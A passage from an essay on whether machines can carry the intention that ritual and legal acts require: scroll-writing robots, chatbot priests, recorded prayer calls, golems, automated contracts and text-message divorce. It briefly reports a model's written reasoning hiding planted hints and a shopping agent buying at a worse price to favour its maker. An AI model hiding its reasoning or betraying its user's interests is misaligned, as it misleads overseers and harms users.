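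Deuteronomy says that the husband shall "write" the get, and the rabbis drew much of their account of writing from this verb. Bleich's *Silk Screened Torah Scrolls* explains the details. According to Rashi, a man who carves away the background until letters stand out has not written them, because he did not form them. The Palestinian Talmud also excludes dripping and spilling ink. Witnesses who cannot write may sign a get by inking in letters that someone has cut out of a blank sheet, since they still form each letter with their own movements. If they poured ink over the sheet, they would not have written anything, even though the marks might look the same.

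Yitzchak Abadi, an American-trained rabbi in Jerusalem, tested these rules with a silk screen whose tiny holes traced a whole column of the Torah. He laid it on parchment and pushed ink across it with a squeegee. A seller offered the scrolls for $18,000, when handwritten ones started at about $30,000. Leading Israeli authorities condemned the method. Most of their objections were about the act of writing. One was that the screen, rather than the hand, shaped the letters. Abadi replied that pushing ink takes pressure and is not the same as spilling it.

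His critics also questioned whether one intention could cover a whole batch. God's name appears throughout the scroll, and a scribe must write it for the sake of its holiness. Many authorities want him to say so before every occurrence. David HaLevi Segal, a seventeenth-century Polish authority, held that if the scroll has already been written, one declaration at the start of each writing session is enough. Under another view, one declaration can cover several names written without a break. This dispute closely resembles the one over how many chickens one tasmiya covers. Jonah Landsopher of Prague took the strictest view. He wanted a separate intention for every letter and said that a general intention for the sheet was of no use.

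Printing had divided the rabbis long before. In the seventeenth century, Yom Tov Lipmann Heller endorsed the press "for every matter that requires writing", while others rejected it because the printer performs no act on the letters. Ovadiah Yosef read one of the permissive authorities as accepting print for a get but not for a scroll. The rabbis in that early dispute all had in mind a hand press worked by a Jew and could not have considered an electric one, where nobody presses the type against the page.

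Forgers have tried to combine printing with writing by hand. *Article on the new robotic device that writes Stam* (2014), from a scribes' forum, describes scrolls printed with incomplete letters, which a scribe then finishes by hand, in order and with the right intention. Israeli police caught a ring doing this in Ashkelon, but released its members after they argued that the method did not break Jewish law.

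Jewish law allows a 3D printer to make the case of a mezuzah, but Aish's *Jewish Objects Created on 3D Printers* says that a scribe must write the text on the parchment inside. Robots can imitate a scribe's lettering. In 2014 an industrial robot at the Jewish Museum in Berlin wrote out the Torah with a nib, but JTA's *At Berlin Jewish Museum, Robot Writes Torah Scroll* (2014) reported that the scroll would not be kosher.

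Menachem Perl, who heads the Tzomet Institute for technology and Jewish law in Israel, told The Jewish Press (2020) that a robot could write a valid scroll if a scribe triggered every letter separately, for example by pressing a button, and wrote the divine names himself. The work would take three months instead of a year. Perl cites machine-made matzah and fringes as precedents. These support the claim that something made by machine can be made for a religious purpose, and one press per letter would satisfy even Landsopher on that point, much as Siraj Desai's one press per chicken satisfies the strictest view of the tasmiya. But the precedents don't show that pressing a button counts as writing, because matzah doesn't have to be shaped by hand to be matzah.

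*Human Involvement in Writing Sacred Texts*, a short answer from a rabbi trained at an Israeli rabbinical centre, considers the reverse case, in which a Jew holds the quill and a machine moves his hand. The rabbi attributes the writing to the machine because the man only held an object. Perl, by contrast, would credit a scribe who never touches the quill. Both answers make sense if the writer is whoever causes each letter to be formed, but the critics of the silk screen wanted the hand to form it. Perl says that the leading authorities would have to agree with his view before anyone relied on it.

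## Prayers, sacraments and blessings performed by machines

A flaw in a Torah scroll spoils one scroll, but a flaw in a Catholic baptism can spoil much more. Baptism is the first of the seven sacraments, the rites through which Catholics believe God gives grace, and nobody can validly receive the others without it. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Gestis Verbisque* (2024), a note from the Vatican's doctrinal office, describes priests who discovered that someone had baptised them with improvised words, such as "in the name of the Creator". Their baptisms were void, so their ordinations were void too, along with the sacraments they had celebrated since. (Any baptisms they had performed correctly would presumably stand, because a person need not be a priest to baptise.)

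According to the note, a sacrament needs "matter", "form" and intention. The matter is a human action, often with something physical such as water or oil, and the form is the words. The minister, the person who performs the rite, must intend to do at least what the Church does. Omnes, a Catholic magazine, traces the requirement of intention to the eleventh canon on the sacraments, which the Council of Trent adopted in 1547.

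A machine would get the words right more reliably than those priests' ministers did. Its difficulty is with the intention.

### What the minister must intend

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued in his *Summa Theologiae* that a baptism requires the minister's intention as well as the correct words and water. People also pour water on one another to get clean, to cure an illness or to play a game, and the minister's intention distinguishes a baptism from these other acts.

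He then considered the objection that a minister is only God's instrument, and that an instrument needs no intention of its own. The objection fits a machine well. Aquinas replied that lifeless instruments need no intention because their user simply moves them, but a minister moves his own limbs, so he must intend to put himself at God's service.

The idea of an instrument also explains why the minister need not be holy, or even believe. Catholics say that the effect comes from God and that the sacrament works *ex opere operato*, by the performance of the rite itself. If an atheist nurse baptises a dying baby at the parents' request, the baptism is valid as long as she pours the water, says the words and means to do what the Church does, even if she thinks it achieves nothing. A device that sprayed the same water and played the same words would not baptise the baby, because it would lack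 that intention.

The required intention is quite minimal. The person baptising must intend to perform the Church's rite and not merely to wash someone. Aquinas thought that a man who baptises somebody for a wicked further purpose has still baptised him. If a priest sets out to baptise a child and his mind wanders during the ceremony, his original intention is enough. The Hazon Ish similarly presumed that matzah begun for the commandment continues to be made for it.

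A priest might form the intention and say the words but leave the pouring to a machine. Aquinas discussed a similar case, in which one person speaks and another immerses. He held that neither baptises, because the speaker cannot truthfully say "I baptise you" while someone else does the washing. A priest reciting beside an automatic font looks rather like the man Usmani saw reciting beside the blade in Canada.

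It seems reasonable to say that a priest who tips a font with a lever does the pouring himself, as he does with a jug, because the font is lifeless. That argument is weaker for a font that runs by itself all afternoon. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith writes that intention makes the sacrament "a truly human act, removed from any automatism". The sentence is about what a minister contributes and doesn't mention machinery, but together with the definition of matter as a human action, it makes an automatic font hard to defend.

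### Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released an app with an animated priest called Father Justin. Users had to speak to the chatbot aloud. The Lamp's *Electric Priest* recounts about two hours of failed attempts to trap it into heresy. In ordinary conversation the chatbot made clear that it could not forgive sins, but it soon gave the standard formula to people who asked for absolution. When the Catholic news site The Pillar tested it with a "confession", it readily offered some spiritual guidance and recited the words of absolution, according to the site's article *I just have to take my lumps*. Another user reported that it had approved baptism with Gatorade.

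Catholic Answers removed the clerical collar from its character Justin within days. Its president, Christopher Check, declined to say that Justin had been laicised, "because he never was a real priest!" (America Magazine, 2024).

Only a priest can absolve, and he also needs the Church's authorisation. The theologian Thomas Rausch made the same point about an "AI Jesus" installation in USA Today's *Confession to a Computer?*, citing the two canons that say so. He added that AI had nothing to do with a sacramental encounter, but the rule about priests is enough to rule out absolution by a machine, just as it would rule out absolution by a layman who recited the formula.

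Baptism is a better test because almost anyone has the standing to perform it. After the chatbot had become plain "Justin", the writer in The Lamp got it to agree that a lay person can baptise, pointed out that it was now a lay person, and asked it to baptise him. It replied that it was "not a real man, but a virtual assistant". Somebody could have supplied the water, but the chatbot would still have lacked the minister's intention to do what the Church does.

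*Gestis Verbisque* holds that a minister normally shows his intention by keeping to the prescribed rite, and that a serious change to the rite raises doubts about what he intended. Catholics therefore don't ordinarily need to ask what he was thinking. This is a sensible way to judge a person, who would rarely go through a baptism word for word without meaning to baptise. Software can reproduce the rite perfectly because the text is in its training data, so following the rite is very little evidence that it intends anything.

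The Vatican has since written about AI mostly in other contexts. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), its long note on artificial and human intelligence, requires that "ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI rests with the human decision-makers" (quoted in Catholic Review). The Church's International Theological Commission has warned that people who put total trust in technology risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God" (reported in Mares 2026). Neither statement adds a rule about sacraments, and probably none was needed.

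Preaching is less settled. Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asked priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. One reason was that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use. The more important reason was that a true homily shares the preacher's faith, and AI "will never be able to share the faith". By that reasoning, an unbelieving priest's sermon also lacks what the pope thinks people come to hear, even though the Mass he celebrates is valid. Leo did not suggest that a homily written by AI invalidates anything, but a congregation that learned AI had written it might still feel like the mother whose son had scheduled his affectionate messages.

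Churches have more room to experiment with blessings outside the sacraments. In 2017, for the 500th anniversary of the Reformation, a regional Protestant church in Germany installed a robot called BlessU-2 in Wittenberg. It raised its arms, shone light from its hands and recited a blessing in the visitor's choice of language. The church said it wanted people to consider whether a blessing needs a human being. A robot can deliver a blessing, as a printed card can, if a blessing is a reminder of God's promise. But if a blessing is one person asking God to care for another, BlessU-2 could deliver one only if the people who set it up were asking on behalf of everyone who would use it.

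### Recorded calls and broadcast prayers

A muezzin calls Muslims to prayer five times a day. The call, or *adhan*, tells people that it is time to pray, and a recording can do that as well as a muezzin can. Phone apps play it in many Muslim homes. But jurists also treat the adhan as an act of worship that a community owes to God.

In 1986 the Islamic Fiqh Council of the Muslim World League, a body of jurists in Mecca separate from the one that issued Resolution 95, ruled that a mosque cannot fulfill its duty to give the call to prayer, the adhan, by playing a tape. The council reasoned that the adhan requires an intention, so a call from a madman or a drunkard is invalid because he has none. It concluded that a taped call is invalid for the same reason, as jurists had concluded about a recorded tasmiya. When the man on the tape made the call, he intended it for an earlier prayer.

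Centuries earlier, al-Kasani had considered when a Muslim must prostrate himself on hearing certain verses of the Quran. He held that the duty applies even when an unbeliever recites the verse, but not when the sound comes from a parrot or an echo, because that is not recitation. The speaker can lack faith but must understand that he is reciting, which is almost exactly where Catholics draw the line for baptism.

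A live broadcast avoids this objection. In 2010 Egypt began replacing the competing muezzins of Cairo's mosques with a single one, whose voice reached the loudspeakers by radio. He intends every call, and the equipment only carries it further than a minaret would. The Mecca council's ruling still counts against the arrangement because it requires someone to give the call in each mosque, and one man's intention, however good, may not fulfil a duty that falls on each congregation separately.

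Prayer led over radio or television shows even more clearly that intention can be present but insufficient. The imam is qualified, is praying at that moment, and intends to lead others. Most jurists still do not allow people at home to follow him, because they understand congregational prayer as a gathering of worshippers in one place, usually in connected rows. Ahmad al-Ghumari, a Moroccan scholar who died in 1960, wrote a treatise defending Friday prayer at home led by an imam on the radio. When the pandemic closed mosques in 2020, most fatwa bodies again ruled against following a remote imam.

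A robot in the imam's place could stand in the same room as the worshippers and bow at the right moments. But worshippers can join an imam's prayer only if his own prayer is valid, and the usual conditions for that include being a Muslim of sound mind. People lined up behind a robot would be following movements and not a prayer. They could still each pray individually and use the robot to keep time.

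### The golem and the quorum

Some passages of Jewish public prayer, such as the Kaddish, require a quorum of ten, called a *minyan*. Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, asked whether a golem, an artificial man, could be one of the ten. Tradition credited his ancestor Elijah of Chelm with making one.

*Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) translates the responsum. Ashkenazi started from a verse in Leviticus in which God is to be sanctified "amongst the children of Israel", which seems to exclude anything not born to Israelites. He set this against a Talmudic saying that whoever raises an orphan is considered to have given birth to him. If the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, a golem made by a righteous Jew might be a child of Israel.

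Ashkenazi decided whether a golem could count as the tenth man for prayers from the end of the story about Rava's artificial man, in which Rabbi Zeira, getting no answer from the creature, told him to return to his dust. Ashkenazi read the prohibition on murder in Genesis as protecting only a person formed inside another person, so he argued that this was not murder. But he reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed something useful, and a tenth man for prayers is useful, so the golem cannot have counted.

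This argument is clever but fragile. Haim Yosef David Azulai, a later rabbi, thought Zeira may simply have feared that the creature would become dangerous, in which case the story proves nothing about prayer. Grossman also points out that the argument leaves unclear why a golem is ineligible. He might be human but not Jewish, or he might not be human. In an addendum, Ashkenazi drew support from the sixteenth-century mystic Moses Cordovero, who thought such a creature had "mere life" but no soul.

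Emden thought his father's question hardly arose, because Jewish law excluded even deaf-mutes on the assumption that their intelligence was weak, and the golem appeared to have none. Tzadok of Lublin, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master, replied that a creature formed as an adult might be mute and still fully intelligent. He excluded it because it has no soul to be rewarded or punished in the world to come, so the commandments do not apply to it. Gershon Leiner thought it possible to create a complete human being, and because he accepted the comparison with the orphan, he held that such a being would count towards the ten and "for all matters".

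Technology challenges Emden's reason for exclusion more than the others, which do not depend on how well the creature talks. Emden took the man's failure to answer in conversation as proof that Rava's creation had no inner life, but any chatbot would now pass that test.

Members of the quorum also need to do very little. Karo's code counts a man who has fallen asleep, because the test is whether he belongs to the people whom the commandments bind. A machine does not belong to them, so it would not count toward the ten even if it processed every word of the service.

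### The Nevins responsum

Conservative Judaism's law committee approved Nevins's responsum by 18 votes to 0 on 19 June 2019. One of his questions was whether a robot could perform a commandment. He answered it largely from the law of agency, which lets one person act for another.

In Jewish law, an agent must normally share the obligation he carries out for someone else. A Jewish farmer could not appoint a non-Jew to separate his tithes. But the Talmud discusses using an animal to deliver the food that a person sets down before the Sabbath to extend how far he may walk that day. If an elephant or a monkey carries the food, the arrangement is valid only if the sender has told another person to receive it from the animal. Rav Hisda adds that the sender must stand and watch the animal. He need not watch the recipient, since the law presumes that an agent completes his task.

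Nevins infers that an obligated person has to begin and complete a ritual act, while an animal or a machine may do something in between. A robot can bring a prayer shawl to a man who cannot leave his bed, but the man has to pray himself. Similarly, a machine may help a person comfort mourners or visit the sick, but may not go in that person's place.

Nevins's second reason is that fulfilling a commandment takes human capacities such as compassion, gratitude and reverence. This is harder to accept as a condition of validity, because plenty of people rush through their morning prayers feeling none of these and aren't told to repeat them. Nevins offers a partial answer: people who lack the capacities of a person still belong to the class of beings who have them. But then validity depends on belonging to that class, as it did for Tzadok, and the feelings explain only why the class matters.

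Nevins's treatment of the Sabbath is less tidy and perhaps more realistic. A smart appliance looks like a tool in its owner's hand because it cannot refuse a task, but it also gathers information and chooses a course of action the owner didn't foresee. Nevins therefore treats a spoken request to it as a partly indirect act and puts it under the rabbinic restriction on asking a non-Jew to work on the Sabbath, which can be set aside for needs such as illness or human dignity. Typing the instructions would be a more serious offence, because typing is itself a form of writing.

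When lives are at stake, he requires a human to do more than begin and end the process. He rules that only humans have the right and the responsibility to make life-and-death decisions, whether in medicine, transport or war. In his view, a moral agent has a body, can die and can feel guilt, and when a machine kills, nobody has to answer for the choice. This requirement differs in kind from the one about prayer, because a machine's decision to let someone die takes effect even if the machine had no right to make it, while a robot's prayer is not a prayer at all.

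He allows an exception when waiting for a human would endanger life, and driverless cars need it constantly. He proposes that the car should first try to keep everyone safe, then accept property damage to avoid killing or badly hurting anyone, and, if a death is unavoidable, protect its own occupants. The last step follows Rabbi Akiva, who said that if two travellers have only enough water for one, the owner of the canteen may drink it because his own life comes first.

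The human decision about a crash comes long before the crash, when someone writes down the car's priorities. It is a batch intention covering every collision the car will ever have, made by people who will never know who was on the road. Nevins may well be right that nothing better is available in the half-second before an impact, but this is much less than the human judgement his general rule seems to imply.

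### Prayer wheels and robot priests

Tibetan Buddhists have used machines in their devotions for centuries. A prayer wheel is a cylinder packed with copies of a mantra, or sacred formula, most often *Om mani padme hum*. On the usual account, turning the wheel earns much the same merit as reciting the mantras inside it, so one turn of a wheel with 10,000 copies counts for about as much as 10,000 recitations. Some wheels fit in the hand, while others turn in a stream, in the wind or in the warm air above a lamp. Believers hold that the water or wind that touches a wheel carries a blessing to other creatures.

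Prayer wheels turned by a stream would have baffled the rabbis who counted the turns of a water wheel. Such prayer wheels may also be hard for Buddhists to explain, because the Buddha identifies karma with intention in an early scripture, and a stream has no intentions.

Part of the explanation is that people supply the intention. Teachers tell people who turn a prayer wheel to begin by wishing to benefit all living beings, to keep their minds on the practice, and to dedicate the merit to others afterwards. Someone who builds a wheel over a stream can have the same wish, and the water then turns the wheel as a continuation of the builder's generosity, much as the bank carries out the tenant's standing order.

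Many Tibetan teachers say that a holy object has power of its own. They tell of an old man who had enough merit to become a monk because, in a former life as a fly, he had followed the smell of dung around a shrine without knowing it was sacred. In this story the merit needs no intention from anybody, although a better motivation is supposed to bring more of it. Catholics, by contrast, say that a sacrament works whatever the minister's holiness, but that the minister must intend to perform it.

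Electric prayer wheels divide opinion. Some Buddhists have even saved the mantra on a computer so that the hard disk will spin it. Others quote Lama Zopa Rinpoche, a prominent Tibetan Buddhist teacher, as saying that the merit of an electric prayer wheel goes to the electric company, and that he preferred people to use their own energy. His reasoning matches Mahmood's argument about the slaughter machine, since it gives the credit to the source of the power.

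Robots have taken on more elaborate rites. In 2017 a Japanese company dressed Pepper, a small humanoid robot, in a priest's robes and offered it to chant sutras and tap a drum at funerals for about 50,000 yen. A human priest might cost several times as much. Tetsugi Matsuo, a Buddhist priest who came to look at it, wanted to know whether a machine could convey the "heart" that he considered the foundation of religion. In 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, unveiled Mindar, an android in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, which preaches on the Heart Sutra. Tensho Goto, a senior priest there, argued that Buddhism is about following the Buddha's path, not believing in a god, so it makes no difference whether a machine, a piece of scrap metal or a tree represents the Buddha. His defence works because a sermon is for its listeners. If it moves them towards the path, it has served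 its purpose, even if Mindar isn't on the path itself. Leo XIV wants preachers to share their own faith, which Mindar cannot do however well it performs.

Many Hindu temples use motorised drums and bells during *aarti*, the rite of waving lamps before a deity. At a festival in Pune in 2017, an engineering firm used a robotic arm to wave the lamp before an image of Ganesha. Worshippers who approve can say that the deity is present in the image and receives the light and sound, whoever or whatever produces them. Writing about such robots in 2023, the anthropologist Holly Walters linked their appeal to Hindu worship's emphasis on correct performance, but she also found that some devotees feared machines would leave worshippers with nothing to do.

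Older Hindu practice suggests how a human could still have a part in a rite performed by a machine. A patron who commissions a rite begins with a *sankalpa*, a declaration of who is worshipping and for what purpose. Priests may then carry out most of the actions for him, and the benefit goes to the patron. On this model, a robotic arm would take over the priests' actions, and the patron would still make the declaration. A traditional priest might object that he contributes more than physical actions, since his training and initiation are what qualify him to approach the deity.

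## Contracts made by software and divorces spoken without intent

Companies have long bought supplies by giving one instruction at the start, much as a patron commissions a Hindu rite. A manager at a carmaker sets the stock level at which the company reorders brake pads. Months later, its computer sends an order to the supplier's computer, which accepts it without anyone at either company knowing. A contract is supposed to be an agreement, and nobody has agreed to this particular order. Yet almost any court would hold that the supplier must deliver the pads and the carmaker must pay.

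This is partly because courts mostly judge agreement by outward signs. In 1952 A. H. Zehmer wrote on a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000. He later claimed he had been drunk and joking, but Virginia's highest court made him sell because Lucy had reasonably taken him seriously. The contracts professor David Hoffman points out in *Agentic...Zombies?* that Lucy also had to believe in the deal himself, so what people think still matters to some extent. French law and other systems that start from a real agreement of minds usually reach similar results by not letting a party rely on a meaning he kept to himself.

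Outward signs are only half of the answer, because the computer's message also has to count as somebody's sign. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the parties' computers can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the computers did or the resulting terms. The act still requires intention, but its official comment explains that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". The manager's settings are therefore a batch intention covering every later order.

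In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on contracts made by automated systems, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to recognise a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree whose act the system's output counts as. Otherwise, it counts as the act of the person who uses the system to produce it, even if the outcome was unexpected. In doubtful cases, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

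The drafters did not use the word "decision" for what such systems produce, to avoid implying that the systems have a will. They also considered a rule on how to establish what a person intended or knew when a machine acted for him, but left this to judges. This was a large omission because even when an order is attributed to the carmaker, the carmaker may still escape the contract if there was a mistake, and the law of mistake often depends on what somebody knew.

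### A price 250 times too high

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers that kept trade going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its quoting program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new offers, so the list of offers gradually shrank.

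B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its prices from the best offers on the list. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the software. He foresaw that the list might be empty, so he programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's system calculated from the thin list of orders that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

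Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. If the other party didn't know but ought to have, a court can still set the contract aside if that party behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning. If the court had considered only what people knew when the trades took place, anyone trading by algorithm would have been immune from the law on mistake, however glaring the error.

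Four of the five judges therefore looked to Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. The program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour could be traced to his choices. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned before the trades, so a programmer who discovers an error and leaves his software running to profit from it would not be protected.

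Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, which was opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the answer obvious. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them have not accepted every absurd result in advance. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested it would harm an innocent third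 party.

The majority called a similar test wholly artificial, because the traders had chosen a method that gave nobody a chance to check the terms before a trade, and had accepted that completed trades were irreversible. These are good reasons for enforcing a bad bargain, but the majority's own test is very hard to fail. A programmer passes if he can imagine one strange market in which a sane buyer would pay 250 times the going rate, even if no such market has ever existed. Mance's test avoids this problem but leaves some uncertainty. The error is plain at 250 times the market rate, but traders might honestly disagree about a price three times the market rate on a volatile day.

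The UN model law has an optional Article 8 that would probably reopen the same argument. It prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay such a price. Whether B2C2 should have known this depends on whether one imagines its staff asleep or watching the trades.

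### Programs that learn

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, but many of the agents that now buy and sell are not deterministic. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a start-up whose AI agent, told to research a market, signs a contract to buy data it needs. Nobody programmed the seller, the price or the terms. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the purchase, and the founder who gave the agent the task may know little more. Browne Jacobson expects the same difficulty in England, in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, because a court would have to attribute knowledge to a party that doesn't have it.

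A court could examine the agent's own record of its reasoning. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, David Hoffman writes that companies are getting good at preserving what the user told the agent, what it was allowed to do and what it did, but that a trustworthy account of why it did it may not exist. He cites tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which planted hints changed the answers of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hints only about a quarter of the time. An agent questioned months later composes a new explanation, and it may compose a different one the next day.

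A court could still apply the majority's test to the person who deploys the agent. If a seller tells his agent to look for buyers whose software is malfunctioning, his intention is clear enough. But if he tells it only to maximise profit, and it learns that such buyers are profitable, neither he nor any programmer has set out to exploit anyone's mistake. Mance's test handles this case better because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind when the contract was made. It would not resolve every dispute, though. If two agents agree on an ambiguous clause, a court may want to know what the parties understood it to mean, but they may have had no understanding of it at all.

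Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, goes further and doubts that the law has any reason to enforce language model output that is entirely disconnected from what people intend. In Hoffman's retelling, one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies "You got a deal!" An onlooker would see an agreement. Toomey thinks enforcing it would be absurd, and concludes that outward signs matter only as evidence of what people meant.

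Hoffman largely accepts the theory but doubts that it will decide many cases. In the disputes he expects, people will have authorised the agent but not the particular transaction, and a supplier will already have shipped the goods. If "my agent did it" were a defence, companies would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did. This seems right, and Toomey's argument doesn't really rule it out, because a person who deploys a purchasing program has formed at least a vague intention, and the supplier has relied on it.

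### Agent or instrument

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because, in law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law, excludes computer programs and calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act uses the phrase "electronic agent", but it also means a tool. Its official comment says that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and leaves the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

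Jewish law also limits agency to persons, which is why the elephant in Nevins's responsum could carry food but could not complete the errand. The Talmud considers the harder case of a courtyard, which can acquire things for its owner much as an agent would. Someone who sends an agent to steal is normally not liable for the theft, but someone who uses his courtyard to take possession of stolen goods is liable. Rav Sama explained that an agent can refuse, while a courtyard receives whatever people put in it. The courtyard's owner is therefore more fully answerable, because nobody else made a choice.

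Whether a program counts as an agent or an instrument can affect whether, and when, its user is bound. If a company tells a human buyer to spend at most $10,000 and she agrees to spend $50,000, the company may not have to pay, unless it gave the seller reason to think she had the authority. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so its user normally bears the whole risk. Hoffman imagines a purchasing program that makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that favours the suppliers. On Monday the staff take delivery as usual. Under agency law, the company may have ratified the clause by keeping the goods. If the program is only an instrument, the company was probably bound on Saturday, so there was nothing to ratify.

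Treating the software as a legal agent would also protect users, because human agents owe their principals loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach her duty of loyalty. If the software is only a tool, it owes no duties, so the customer would need a claim against the company that supplied it.

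But the agent label could also make it easier to avoid liability for harm. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose work is discussed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), notes that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. An operator might therefore escape liability by failing to control its AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* would instead require every AI agent to be registered to a responsible legal person before it could do business. Legislators could also combine parts of both labels, treating the program as its user's instrument towards the seller while still requiring the company that supplies it to be loyal to the user.

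In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission", as Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* reports. The tribunal awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. The airline was therefore liable for a careless statement, whether or not anyone had promised anything, though people often cite the case as if the tribunal had enforced the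 chatbot's promise.

### Divorce in jest

Zehmer lost his farm because Lucy believed him. If Lucy had realised he was joking, there would have been no sale. Most Sunni jurists are much stricter about divorce. They hold that a husband who tells his wife "you are divorced" as a joke has divorced her, even if she knows he is joking.

They rely on a report from Abu Hurayra, a companion of the Prophet, in the hadith collections of Abu Dawud and al-Tirmidhi. According to the report, three things count as serious whether a person is serious or joking: marriage, divorce, and taking back a divorced wife. The rule applies only to explicit words. If the husband says "go back to your family", he may want her to visit her parents, so the words end the marriage only if he meant them to. Hanafi jurists also accept some circumstances as evidence of what he meant, such as an argument about divorce.

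Even explicit words of divorce take effect only if the husband understands them and means to say them, though he need not mean to end his marriage. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist, wrote in his manual *Minhaj al-Talibin* that a man who says the words in his sleep has not divorced his wife. Neither has a foreigner who repeats the Arabic formula without knowing what it means, or a man whose tongue slips, although a judge will want evidence of the slip. But a man who says the words to a woman in the dark, thinking she is a stranger, has divorced her if she turns out to be his wife.

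Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, defended the rule by arguing that the husband chooses whether to say the words, but God's law determines their effect. The rule also has a practical justification, much like Austin's objection to Hippolytus. If joking were a defence, a husband could divorce his wife in anger and claim the next day that he had been joking, and she would never know whether she was married.

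Ibn al-Qayyim did not extend this to commerce, because marriage and divorce involve God's rights, which people may not treat as a joke, whereas a sale concerns only the rights of the parties. Hanafis and Hanbalis accordingly do not hold a man to a sale made in jest. American judges have come close to the reverse. A Virginia court enforced the farm sale, but in 1870 a New Jersey court annulled the marriage of two young people who had dared each other into marrying on the way home from an outing. American courts hold a joker to his words when somebody has relied on them.

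Shia jurists reject divorce in jest. They require the husband to intend the divorce and to pronounce a set formula before two upright witnesses.

### Divorce by text message

The rules differ for written divorces. Al-Nawawi held that if a man who can speak writes out a divorce without intending it, the divorce has no effect. Words that would be explicit aloud are therefore ambiguous on paper, since he might be copying a text or trying out a pen. Hanafis require no proof of intention if the husband writes a proper letter addressed to his wife.

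In 2003 a sharia court near Kuala Lumpur upheld a divorce that a husband had sent by text message. A religious adviser to the Malaysian government defended the ruling, saying that a text message was "just another form of writing". Malaysian law punishes husbands who pronounce a divorce outside court without permission, so such a message can be both valid and an offence. In India, by contrast, a 2019 statute makes a Muslim husband's instant, irrevocable divorce void in any form, including electronic, and allows up to three years in prison for pronouncing one, which puts the husband in the same position as Austin's bigamist.

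The older rules also suggest how jurists might treat messages sent by software. Suppose a husband writes "you are divorced", meaning it, schedules the message for Friday and forgets about it. Al-Nawawi discussed a letter saying "when this letter reaches you, you are divorced", and held that the divorce takes effect when the letter arrives, whatever the husband is thinking about that day. The scheduled message looks very similar, unless he cancels it in time.

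If a chatbot drafts the message and he sends it unread, he has not meant to use those words. On al-Nawawi's approach he should still be married, though a judge might not believe him. If he has told an AI assistant to manage his correspondence and it sends the message unprompted, the case for a divorce is weaker still. Islamic law lets a husband appoint an agent to divorce his wife, but he has appointed nobody, and the assistant is not a person. Under the UN model law, a purchase order sent in the same way would count as his even if he did not expect it.

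### Wills and weddings

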